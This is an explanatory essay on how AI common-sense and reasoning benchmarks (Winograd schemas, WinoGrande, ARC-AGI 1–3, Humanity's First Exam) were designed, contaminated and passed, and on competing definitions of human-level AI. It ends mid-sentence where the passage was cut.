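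The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big. What is too big?

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so the reader has to know something about objects and containers. Levesque named these pairs after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar one in the early 1970s. The test has no human judges whom a program could win over, and a program that guesses will get about half the answers right.

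The changed word was supposed to defeat programs that rely only on which words tend to occur together. "Trophy" and "suitcase" appear in both versions, and neither has much to do with "big" or "small", so such a program has no basis for changing its answer. Levesque and his colleagues warned against careless questions that can be answered from word associations alone. If a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program can choose the racecar merely because the word often appears near "fast".

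"The Winograd Schema Challenge" first claims that anything that answers a series of such questions correctly is very probably thinking in the full sense that people do. The paper then retreats to a more cautious claim, that it is very probably showing behaviour that people would call thinking in a person.

For several years programs did badly. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first result above chance to 2018, when a system got 57.1 per cent of the 285 original questions right. A year later RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, reached 90.1 per cent.

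A language model can attempt a schema by replacing the pronoun with each candidate in turn and picking the more probable sentence. For example, it compares the probability of "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too big" with that of the same sentence ending in "the suitcase is too big". Levesque and his colleagues had tried to rule out a different statistical method, one that relies only on which words tend to appear together. The model bases its probabilities on the whole sentence, and after training on billions of words, those probabilities may reflect the fact that big things don't fit in small ones. Whether that amounts to common sense depends partly on how the model got its score.

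### Contamination, surface cues and WinoGrande

A high score can mislead in two ways. The first is contamination, where the questions or answers were in the training data, so the model may have memorized them. The original schemas were on a public website, and language models are trained on text from the web. The second is a surface cue, a pattern in the wording that gives away the answer without the knowledge the question is meant to test, like the link between "racecar" and "fast". Question writers may not notice such a cue, because they answer by thinking about the situation.

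In 2019, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released WinoGrande, a set of problems they had filtered by machine to try to remove those with cues. Online workers wrote about 44,000 new problems, and others checked that people could answer them. The researchers then used RoBERTa to turn each problem into a list of numbers. They trained many simple classifiers on random samples of these lists and had them predict the answers to the remaining problems. If most of the classifiers got a problem right, it probably contained a cue, since they were too simple to reason about it. The researchers threw out the most predictable problems and repeated the process, which left about 12,000.

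People scored 94 per cent on WinoGrande, and the best model 79 per cent. But after Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on problems from this harder test, it scored 90.1 per cent on the original Winograd Schema Challenge. They warned that such scores might overstate how much common sense machines had.

In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested that suspicion. They gave credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right, so a model that always chose the trophy would score zero. Under this scoring, models that had not practised on schemas did no better than chance. The stricter scoring alone can't explain this, because a model that gets 90 per cent of single sentences right gets at least 80 per cent of pairs right, even if every mistake falls in a different pair. Much of the apparent common sense had therefore come from practice.

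That explanation works less well for later models. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent on WinoGrande after seeing only five examples. Some of the questions may have been in its training data, but memorization can't easily explain today's models' results on the newly written variants in *Humanity's First Exam*.

### Who held which view before the pass

Several people said in advance that passing Turing's test would be enough. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, treats a pass by 2029 as the achievement of artificial intelligence. An argument in Nature that machines already have human-level intelligence relies partly on Jones and Bergen's result. Kurzweil can't yet use that result to claim his bet, because the rules require eight hours of conversation, as The Daily Dot noted when Goostman was in the news.

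The complaint that the test measures gullibility is also old. In 1962 Weizenbaum was writing about how to fool observers, and Jones and Bergen cite critics from 1964 and 1995 who thought human judges too fallible. ELIZA's score of 23 per cent gives the complaint some support, though many participants who chose ELIZA did so because they thought an AI would not be so rude. But gullibility alone can't explain GPT-4.5's score. An interrogator who believes everyone still has to choose between two witnesses, and should pick the machine half the time. To win 73 per cent of games, GPT-4.5 had to write messages that looked more human than the human witness's.

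Others had never thought it a good test. Block argued against it with his lookup machine in 1981, and Minsky was mocking the Loebner contest in 1995. Neither was moving the goalposts, since they objected long before GPT-4.5 passed. Someone who came to doubt the test only afterwards could still find a good reason in Jones and Bergen's transcripts. Turing imagined interrogators setting chess problems and asking for sonnets, but most of those in the transcripts chatted. Bergen now says of the test that "increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness".

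The Winograd challenge has a clearer record, because two of the people who set the standard later reviewed the result. In 2012 Davis and Morgenstern said that correct answers would very probably show thinking. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), which they co-wrote, accepts that machines have largely beaten the challenge as first formulated, but suggests that flaws in it may partly explain why. It says the sentences only "seem to require" common sense. Like Hofstadter after chess, Davis and Morgenstern lowered the value of a test they had endorsed, and they did it openly and with evidence, including Elazar's experiments. That evidence concerned models that needed training on schemas. To discount a model that does well without such training, a critic would need to find contamination or new cues, and could look for them by writing schemas that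 no model has seen.

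## Tests of learning something new: the ARC-AGI series

New questions protect a test against memorised answers, but a system may still have practised on thousands of questions of the same kind. Chollet tried to prevent this with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, which he released in 2019 with his paper on measuring intelligence. Every puzzle follows a different rule, which the test-taker has to work out from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. The best AI systems now score above 95 per cent on all three.

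### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. Without its subscripts, his formula is

I = Avg [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

Avg is the average over all tasks in a chosen range, such as the tasks people can learn. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value of reaching that level. C is one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only courses of training that bring the system up to θ, so a system that learns the task only some of the time gets a lower total.

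The other three symbols depend on S, the shortest program that solves the task. H(S) is the length of S in bits, and H(S | x) is the number of bits still needed to produce S given x.

P = [H(S) − H(S | system)] / H(S)

E = Σ [H(S | system) − H(S | system, new data)] / H(S)

GD = H(S | training solution, system) / H(S)

P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system has before training. E is experience, the relevant new information that the system receives, added up over every step of training. GD is generalisation difficulty, the share of the full solution still missing when the original system is combined with the "training solution", which is the shortest program that gets all the training examples right.

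Chollet gives a small example of how the simplest rule that fits the training data can leave out something the learner needs for new cases. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled false and 0.15 is labelled true. The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but the next number, −0.1, is also labelled true.

Suppose four systems reach the same skill at one task, and ω and θ are both 1. These invented figures show how differently the formula can rate them:

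| System | GD | P | E | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns quickly from a few examples | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Learns slowly from the same kind of examples | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Builders wrote in most of the solution | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Practised on almost every possible case | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

Chollet says that unlimited priors or training data let developers reach any level of skill. Built-in knowledge raises the measure of priors (P) and lowers generalization difficulty (GD), because the system has less left to work out. Exhaustive practice also lowers GD, because a program that fits the practice cases already handles nearly everything in the test.

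No general method can calculate H exactly, so nobody can use the formula to score a real system. Chollet offered it as a guide for designing tests and did not claim it was the one true definition. In his view, a good test uses tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, assumes only knowledge people are born with, and leaves no way to practise beforehand.

### One puzzle and two ways to solve it

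ARC-AGI-1 began with 1,000 puzzles, of which Chollet kept 200 private. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids of coloured squares, with an input and an output in each pair. The test-taker then sees a new input grid and has to draw the output, choosing its size and the colour of every square. One wrong square makes the answer wrong. The puzzles rely on ideas such as objects, small numbers, symmetry, and inside and outside, and they contain no words or pictures of real things.

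In one puzzle, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. In the first pair of grids in a simplified version, a red bar starts three squares to the left of a blue block and ends up beside it. A solver might guess "move red three squares to the right". That guess fails on the second pair, where the red bar starts five squares above the blue block and ends up resting on top of it. The rule "move red towards blue until they touch" fits both pairs. In the test grid, red might start below blue, at a distance that appears in neither example, and the rule still gives the answer.

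A computer can also find the rule by brute force. A programmer writes a library of simple operations on grids, such as rotating, recolouring, cropping and moving an object until it hits something. The computer tries these operations in every combination, keeps any combination that turns all the example inputs into the right outputs, and applies it to the test grid. With 100 operations, there are 100 million sequences of four steps. The computer can check each attempt against the examples, so it doesn't need a good first guess.

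According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a brute-force program of this kind won the first ARC competition in 2020 with a score of about 20 per cent, and the same approach dominated for three more years. Chollet later estimated that brute enumeration could reach at most about 50 per cent. Language models did far worse, with GPT-3 scoring zero in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5 per cent in 2024.

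In 2019 Chollet suggested that a program that could solve ARC at a human level would be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. But he warned that this could prove as wrong as Newell's hopes for chess if ARC had "unforeseen vulnerabilities to unintelligent shortcuts".

### o3 and the price of a high score

In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 became the first language model to do well on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet reported the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The foundation used 100 semi-private puzzles, which it does not publish but has to send to the companies' servers during testing. When o3 made six attempts at each puzzle, it scored 75.7 per cent at a cost of about $26 a puzzle. When it made 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5 per cent at about $4,560 a puzzle. The foundation had paid people about $5 a puzzle. (The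 figures for o3 use a later price list, because OpenAI had not set a price at the time.)

OpenAI had trained the preview on 75 per cent of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. The rules allowed this, and the test puzzles were different. But a model trained on the format may need less skill to solve new puzzles in it, and the foundation had no version without this training for comparison.

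The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 gives a partial comparison. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI had not trained this version directly on the puzzles, and that it scored only 41 per cent on its low setting and 53 per cent on its medium one. But it was also a different model with less computing power available, so the lack of direct training may explain only part of the drop.

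Chollet called the December scores a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, not merely the result of brute force, and pointed out that no amount of extra computing would have brought GPT-4 to the same level. But he guessed that o3 still did a great deal of search, exploring many possible chains of reasoning much as AlphaZero explores lines of play, and using its knowledge of language to identify the promising ones. At the expensive setting, o3 produced about 57 million tokens, or pieces of text, for each puzzle.

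He also wrote that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. The foundation had already been working on a replacement for two years. By then, a combination of cheap competition programs could also solve 81 per cent of the private puzzles.

### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

ARC-AGI-2 kept the coloured grids but made the rules more complicated. A puzzle may require several steps in order or combine rules that affect one another. A shape may also have a meaning that applies only in that puzzle, such as telling the solver which colour to use. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people need about 300 seconds for an average puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. (The paper that introduced ARC-AGI-2 gave a shorter average of 2.7 minutes.)

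Brute force takes much more computation when rules are longer, because with 100 operations to choose from, every extra step multiplies the number of candidates by 100. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger built a search program without a neural network that solved 13.33 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles. The released o3 scored under 3 per cent on the semi-private puzzles.

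The foundation listed the human score as 100 per cent, meaning that two or more people had solved at least part of each puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates from the foundation's own charts that the average tester solved at most 53 per cent of the semi-private puzzles they tried. By that standard, AI passed the average tester around the end of 2025, when ARC Prize reported 37.6 per cent for the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for a system that the company Poetiq had built on Gemini 3 Pro.

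GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5 per cent by July 2026, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8 per cent in November. Small systems also improved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the foundation's competition, where programs have to run offline, rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026.

The foundation suspects that developers produced some of this skill by training models on large numbers of similar puzzles. A computer can check answers to grid puzzles automatically, so a company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and train on the correct solutions, millions of times over. ARC's files represent colours as numbers, and the foundation's evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC.

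This shows that the model's training included ARC material, which is unsurprising for a famous public benchmark, but not how much of the score came from practice. Still, the design has a real flaw that makes such practice possible. Chollet had wanted tasks for which nobody could produce unlimited training data, and grid puzzles no longer met that requirement once models could write and check puzzles themselves.

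### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The foundation published 25 and kept 110 private. It made the private games harder and deliberately different from the public ones. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or, in some games, click on a square. The game waits for each action, so reflexes don't matter. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

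One ARC-AGI-3 game has a container, some paint and a small picture in the corner. The player has to discover that one key turns the container and another dips it in the paint, then work out that the aim is to copy the picture. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 played it in spring 2026. By its sixth action the model had observed what both keys did, but it never connected the two effects, and it scored zero. Models treated some other games as Tetris or Breakout and followed the wrong rules. Sometimes a model cleared the first level by luck, kept using its mistaken theory and got stuck on the next level.

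The foundation also rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 tries, to stop players from winning by trial and error. It had good reason to, since the two best programs in a 2025 trial competition had mostly explored as many actions as they could. The better one scored 12.58 per cent.

The scoring rule also penalises trial and error. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a, the level score is

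(h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. The foundation weights each level by its number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. Here is an invented case in which an AI clears four levels out of five:

| Level and weight | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
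|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 40 | not finished | 0 | 0 |

The AI cleared 80 per cent of the levels but earned 5.5 points out of 15, or 36.7 per cent. It could not have scored above 66.7 per cent at any speed, because the four levels it finished carry only 10 of the 15 points. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

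### Which people set the baseline

Accounts of the human baseline differ because the foundation changed it. At the launch in March 2026, h was the number of actions taken by the second-best of about ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April the foundation switched to the median player's count on each level and raised the maximum level score from 1 to 1.15.

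ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the reasons for the two changes. On at least one level, a lucky early choice could decide who set the record, so a score based on the second-best player partly measured luck. A player could also beat the baseline on every level but one and still finish below 100 per cent. The foundation says the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

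The foundation calculates the median only from players who completed the level. If four people complete it, the baseline is the third-fastest. The median tester by this definition is therefore better than the median person who attempted the level.

The testers were members of the public in San Francisco who were not selected for skill at puzzles. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. They had one attempt at each game they played, without instructions. The foundation says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two testers finished each one. On the 25 public games, testers succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts (42 per cent). All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest.

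The launch slogan in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%", was therefore misleading. The human figure is the share of games that somebody could finish, while the AI figure is a score based on squared efficiency. *momom2's Shortform*, on LessWrong, called the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its statistics to get the result it wanted. That is a fair criticism of the slogan, but the gap was real. An AI that cleared three of the five levels in every game at the baseline speed would have scored 40 per cent, whereas the March models scored close to zero.

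### From 0.26 to 100 per cent

The models improved much faster than they had on either earlier version. The dates and scores from July onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Best models at launch | 0.26% |
| April, under the revised rules | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
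| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% |

By mid-November, models from Google and Anthropic had also passed 97 per cent. The foundation's offline competition was harder for AI because entrants could not use the largest models. The winning team scored 72.56 per cent.

GPT-6 Astra also has a much lower official score of 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation tested the model with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model during a test, which sets what the model sees, remembers and can use. Under the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write down and lost the rest of its reasoning between requests. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long histories.

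In the Standard condition, Astra lost its train of thought after every move and had to rely on its notes. It developed a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the steps it planned, but still lost a lot of information. With the Provider Adapter, it ran about 3.7 times as fast and used 49 per cent fewer tokens on the runs that it solved under both harnesses.

Memory mattered more to Astra's scores than how long it reasoned. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every setting, even with its extra reasoning switched off. Under the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent.

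Some harnesses make a score meaningless. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one while working with three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game, but it scored zero on another with or without the harness. The gain seems to have come from the researchers' own ideas about the games. The Provider Adapter contains no such ideas. It gives the model continuous memory, which the human testers also had, so 99.9 per cent is the fairer figure for comparing Astra with people. The Standard result is more useful for comparing models from different companies, because all the models play under the same conditions.

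The harness also affects how sudden the progress looks. The foundation began reporting results from both harnesses when it tested Astra, so the July scores probably came from the Standard one. If so, scores on the same harness rose from 30 to 63 per cent between late July and early September, and better memory accounts for the rest of the increase.

### Fewer actions than people

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. On average it used 51.7 per cent fewer per level, or about 19 actions for every 40 the median player needed.

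The foundation had thought that an AI might eventually solve the games but would still need far more exploration than a person. It now says that this is true of brute-force programs but not of the best models. Once these models have learned how a game works, they usually play about as efficiently as people do.

The result also counts against the view that models only recombine what they have practised. A player who understands nothing has to press keys to find out what happens, and Astra used fewer key presses than most people who finished. Developers may have trained their models on similar games, which the foundation had warned would inflate scores, and outsiders can't easily check whether they did. But the private games differ from the public ones, so practice on the public games would not automatically have helped.

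In Chollet's formula, the number of actions is a reasonable measure of E, the experience a system needs with a new task, but it doesn't measure P. Before playing the games, Astra had been exposed to far more text and had far more practice than any person, and nobody knows how much of that was relevant. People also bring years of experience with objects, tools and other games. The result shows that Astra learned these games with less experience of them than people needed, which is most of what the benchmark set out to measure. It doesn't settle whether Astra or people are more intelligent by Chollet's full definition.

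The scoring rule does not count thinking time or money. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's formula also leaves out the cost of computing, though he suggested that others might add it.

### What the makers said before and after

In January 2026, the foundation wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* that it hoped the scoring would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn. In the launch paper, it called ARC-AGI-3 the only unsaturated benchmark of its kind that it knew of, and said that machines capable of "highly efficient adaptation to produce paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach. To beat the benchmark, a system must match human efficiency on average across the private games. When the foundation published the human data, it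 wrote that "we do not yet have AGI" and offered the dataset as evidence.

After Astra met the standard, the foundation called the result a major milestone and a step change in what models can do. It did not call Astra AGI, and said it had made clear at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI. Chollet had said the same about the first version in 2024. The "receipt" remark is consistent with this, because it implies that failing the test proves AGI is missing, but not that passing proves AGI has arrived. This doesn't settle whether it is fair to keep replacing tests on these terms.

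The foundation said it was cautious because the games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas real-world problems are often open-ended.

The foundation has been preparing a successor since the spring. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports that, at the launch, the foundation had already started on version 4 and was planning version 5, with yearly releases if progress justified them. In its report on Astra, the foundation said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own abilities, but it did not announce a finished test.

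### When nobody can find an easy task

Chollet's standard for AGI is that nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He also uses it to decide when to stop making new versions of ARC-AGI. It is hard to show that AI has met the standard, because such tasks might exist even if nobody has found them. In TBPN Digest's looser version, the field can declare AGI once ARC runs out of gaps to test, but one foundation could run out of ideas long before the gaps disappear.

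The rule also leaves "easy" and "hard" undefined. *Humanity's First Exam*, the set of simple questions by Kelly and colleagues, shows how much the definitions of these two words matter. They set out to write the kind of questions the rule describes. In one, a model has to count the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that aren't steaming. Every original question had to be easy to explain and need no special knowledge, and a model's failure on it had to look absurd.

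When Kelly and colleagues wrote the original questions in May and June 2026, they easily found ones that models failed, but their standard for "hard" was low. They tried each question four times on each of five models and counted it as hard if there was even one mistake in the 20 attempts. They also misjudged how easy some questions were for people. Four people tried each of 315 candidate questions, and individuals got 80.3 per cent right. On about a fifth of the questions, fewer than three of the four succeeded. Kelly and colleagues dropped those questions and later removed others that were ambiguous or faulty.

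By November the five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on the remaining questions in a single try, higher than individual people did. If "hard" means that AI does worse than people, this exam no longer contains many of the tasks that Chollet's rule requires.

Those models averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right every time on a whole family of four similar questions. To calculate this, Kelly and colleagues let each model try every question six times. The score for a question is the probability that four of those six attempts, drawn at random, are all correct, so five correct attempts out of six score 5/15, or one third. The family's score is the product of its four question scores. A model that makes one mistake in 24 attempts therefore scores only one third for that family.

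People might do much worse on this measure. Individuals averaged 90.8 per cent on the original questions. Someone with that chance of getting each answer right would get 16 in a row right only 21 per cent of the time, if their mistakes were independent. People's mistakes may well cluster on certain questions, as the models' do, which would raise the figure, but nobody has measured it. The 86 per cent matters to anyone who wants to rely on a model without checking its work, but it doesn't show that people are more reliable.

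A few questions still look like the tasks in Chollet's rule. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model on the exam, almost always failed about 2 per cent of the questions, or roughly 11 of the 544. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, although the models rarely missed the other three questions. But Kelly and colleagues tested people only on the original question in each family, so the variants that models failed may not be easy for people.

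Across the exam's 19 kinds of question, those that were easier for people tended to be harder for models, which also suggests where designers should look. Models almost always got logical deduction right, although people did worst on it. The models' worst results came on tasks that people find easy, such as counting objects and reading text in pictures. They often made mistakes when one object partly hid another, as with keys bunched on a ring.

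Designers can still find gaps, but models now close them faster. No model scored above 75 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. Models passed 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 within 16 months and on ARC-AGI-3 in just over five months. The three versions differ too much for an exact comparison, but this trend is better evidence of how close AI is to meeting the rule than any single score.

These tests take place entirely on a screen. Chollet's rule has no such limit, and the foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. If those skills include tidying a kitchen or folding laundry, it is still easy to name tasks that ordinary people can do and robots usually can't.

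## Human level compared with whom, and on how many tasks

Chollet's rule compares machines with ordinary people. Other standards for AGI compare them with skilled adults, university graduates or the best expert in each field. A verdict of "human level" also depends on whether a good average across tasks is enough, how often the machine may fail, and what tools and time the machine and the people each get.

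### One machine, several verdicts

Suppose a machine and a large number of people take five tests, with these invented scores out of 100:

| Task | Machine | Typical person | Median specialist in that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a contract | 92 | 40 | 90 |
| Arithmetic | 85 | 60 | 95 |
| Translating a letter | 90 | 20 | 95 |
| Planning a journey | 80 | 75 | 90 |
| Counting objects in a photo | 45 | 95 | 98 |
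| Average | 78.4 | 58 | 93.6 |

The machine's average score across the five tasks is about 20 points higher than the typical person's. If it has to match the typical person at every task, it fails, because it counts objects badly. It also fails against the median specialists, who beat it at four of the five tasks.

But nobody is a specialist at all five tasks. A translator who is typical at the other four averages 73, and the other specialists average less. The machine's average is higher than any single specialist's but lower than the whole team's.

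Tools can reverse the result. With a calculator and translation software, the typical person might score 98 in arithmetic and 90 in translation, for an average of 79.6, just above the machine's. A limit of one minute per task would then lower most people's scores on the contract but might not lower the machine's.

The number and kind of tasks matter as much as the choice of people. If the test had four visual tasks like counting objects instead of one, and the scores on each matched those on the original, the machine's average would fall to 65.9 and the average for a typical person without tools would rise to 71.9.

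A firm that wants to replace its translator with a machine only needs to compare the machine with translators, but whether the machine is generally intelligent depends on how many tasks it can do at a human level.

### A typical person or the full human range

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped popularize the term AGI, compares machines with the typical person. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus quotes a 2023 post in which Legg defined AGI as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. Legg now calls this kind of standard minimal AGI.

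Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and runs it, asks for much more than that. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

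The 1911 test would avoid contamination, since nothing written by then contains the finished theory. But it would be hard to run fairly, because far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model trains on, and a failure might only mean that the system had too little training data. The test is also extremely demanding as a comparison with people. Physicists of the time had access to much the same knowledge and almost none of them found the theory, so a machine that failed could still be the equal of nearly all of them.

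In his 2023 post, Legg complained that some people wanted to set the bar so high that most humans wouldn't pass it. He took this as a sign of how much progress AI had made. The consultancy Forrester's September 2026 blog post *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes a similar complaint, that several of Marcus's requirements for AGI look more like requirements for superintelligence.

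Most people would also fail Legg's standard if they had to meet it at every task. Half of all people beat the median at any one task, but if ten abilities were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would beat the median at all ten. People's abilities do correlate, however. If the correlation is 0.5 for every pair and scores follow a bell curve, the figure is 1 in 11 for ten abilities and 1 in 101 for a hundred. "Virtually all" allows for a few failures, but a machine that met Legg's standard would still have a more even set of abilities than most people.

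Marcus replied that Legg was lowering the standard, like lowering a basketball rim from 10 feet to 7. People are bad at long arithmetic, but Marcus wouldn't buy a calculator that was only better than the average person, because he expects a calculator to be right every time. He thought an AGI should do what people ask of it, decline what it can't do, and "have the wisdom to know the difference".

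He also denied that he was the one who had moved the goalposts. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists Marcus's 2022 definition, which requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". So he had asked for reliability before this dispute began.

The calculator is a poor guide to what "human level" means. People make mistakes in arithmetic, so a machine that was only as reliable as people would make them too and still meet the reliability condition that Marcus set in 2022. It is sensible to demand that a tool be right every time, but a test of human-level intelligence that required this would rule out every human.

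### DeepMind's levels

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale, Levels of AGI, in place of a single threshold. It separates performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) from generality (the range of tasks it can do that well). Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* gives pocket calculators as an example of superhuman but narrow machines, and the first large language models as an example of general but barely articulate ones.

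| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4, Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans |

Each of these ranks can apply to a narrow system or a general one. AlphaGo, for example, is a narrow Virtuoso. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), general systems of about 2024 had reached only the Emerging level. The machine in the invented example would probably be Emerging too, since it beats the typical person at four tasks but the median specialist at only one.

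The word "skilled" makes the Competent level much harder to reach than it sounds. Most adults can't translate Finnish at all, so matching the median Finnish translator is far harder than matching Legg's typical person, although both standards use a median.

Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* points out that Morris and her colleagues didn't specify which tasks to use for their scale, how many of them make a system general, or how to measure the human level. Morris called the choice of tasks "an active area of research". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) cites a complaint by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that a system on this scale can only be narrow or general. They propose five degrees of generality instead.

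A scale makes it harder to move the goalposts all at once, because a machine can reach one level without anyone having to declare that AGI has arrived. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds no fixed procedure for revising the levels or the benchmarks behind them, which leaves revisions largely to the company whose models they would rank. In May 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which builds on the levels, still found that existing efforts lacked robust comparisons with human performance.

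### Ten abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song, Marcus and colleagues, calls AGI "a constantly moving goalpost" and tries to give it a fixed definition. It requires an AGI to match or surpass a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists use to design intelligence tests. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in one version of the theory. They left out six physical or sensory abilities and adapted the rest into ten, each worth 10 points out of 100.

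| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The sample questions include the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many graduates would get both wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a score of 100 means having mastered everything they test, which is more than having a degree. Legg's complaint therefore also applies to this standard.

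In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Some of the progress since GPT-5 couldn't raise the total anyway. The mathematics tests go no further than calculus, and GPT-5 already had full marks on them, so a model that could prove new theorems would score no higher in mathematics. This cap is sensible in a measure of human level, because it limits how far exceptional skill in one area can make up for weakness in another.

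A system could still score 90 in total with a zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because the system would have to relearn its situation in every conversation. They warn that the total can be misleading and recommend publishing all ten scores. They also warn about workarounds, such as giving a model a very long text to consult instead of a memory. The last example matters for Astra, whose score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on how much of its reasoning the harness preserved.

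Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter way to combine the scores. His general formula for n abilities with scores s is

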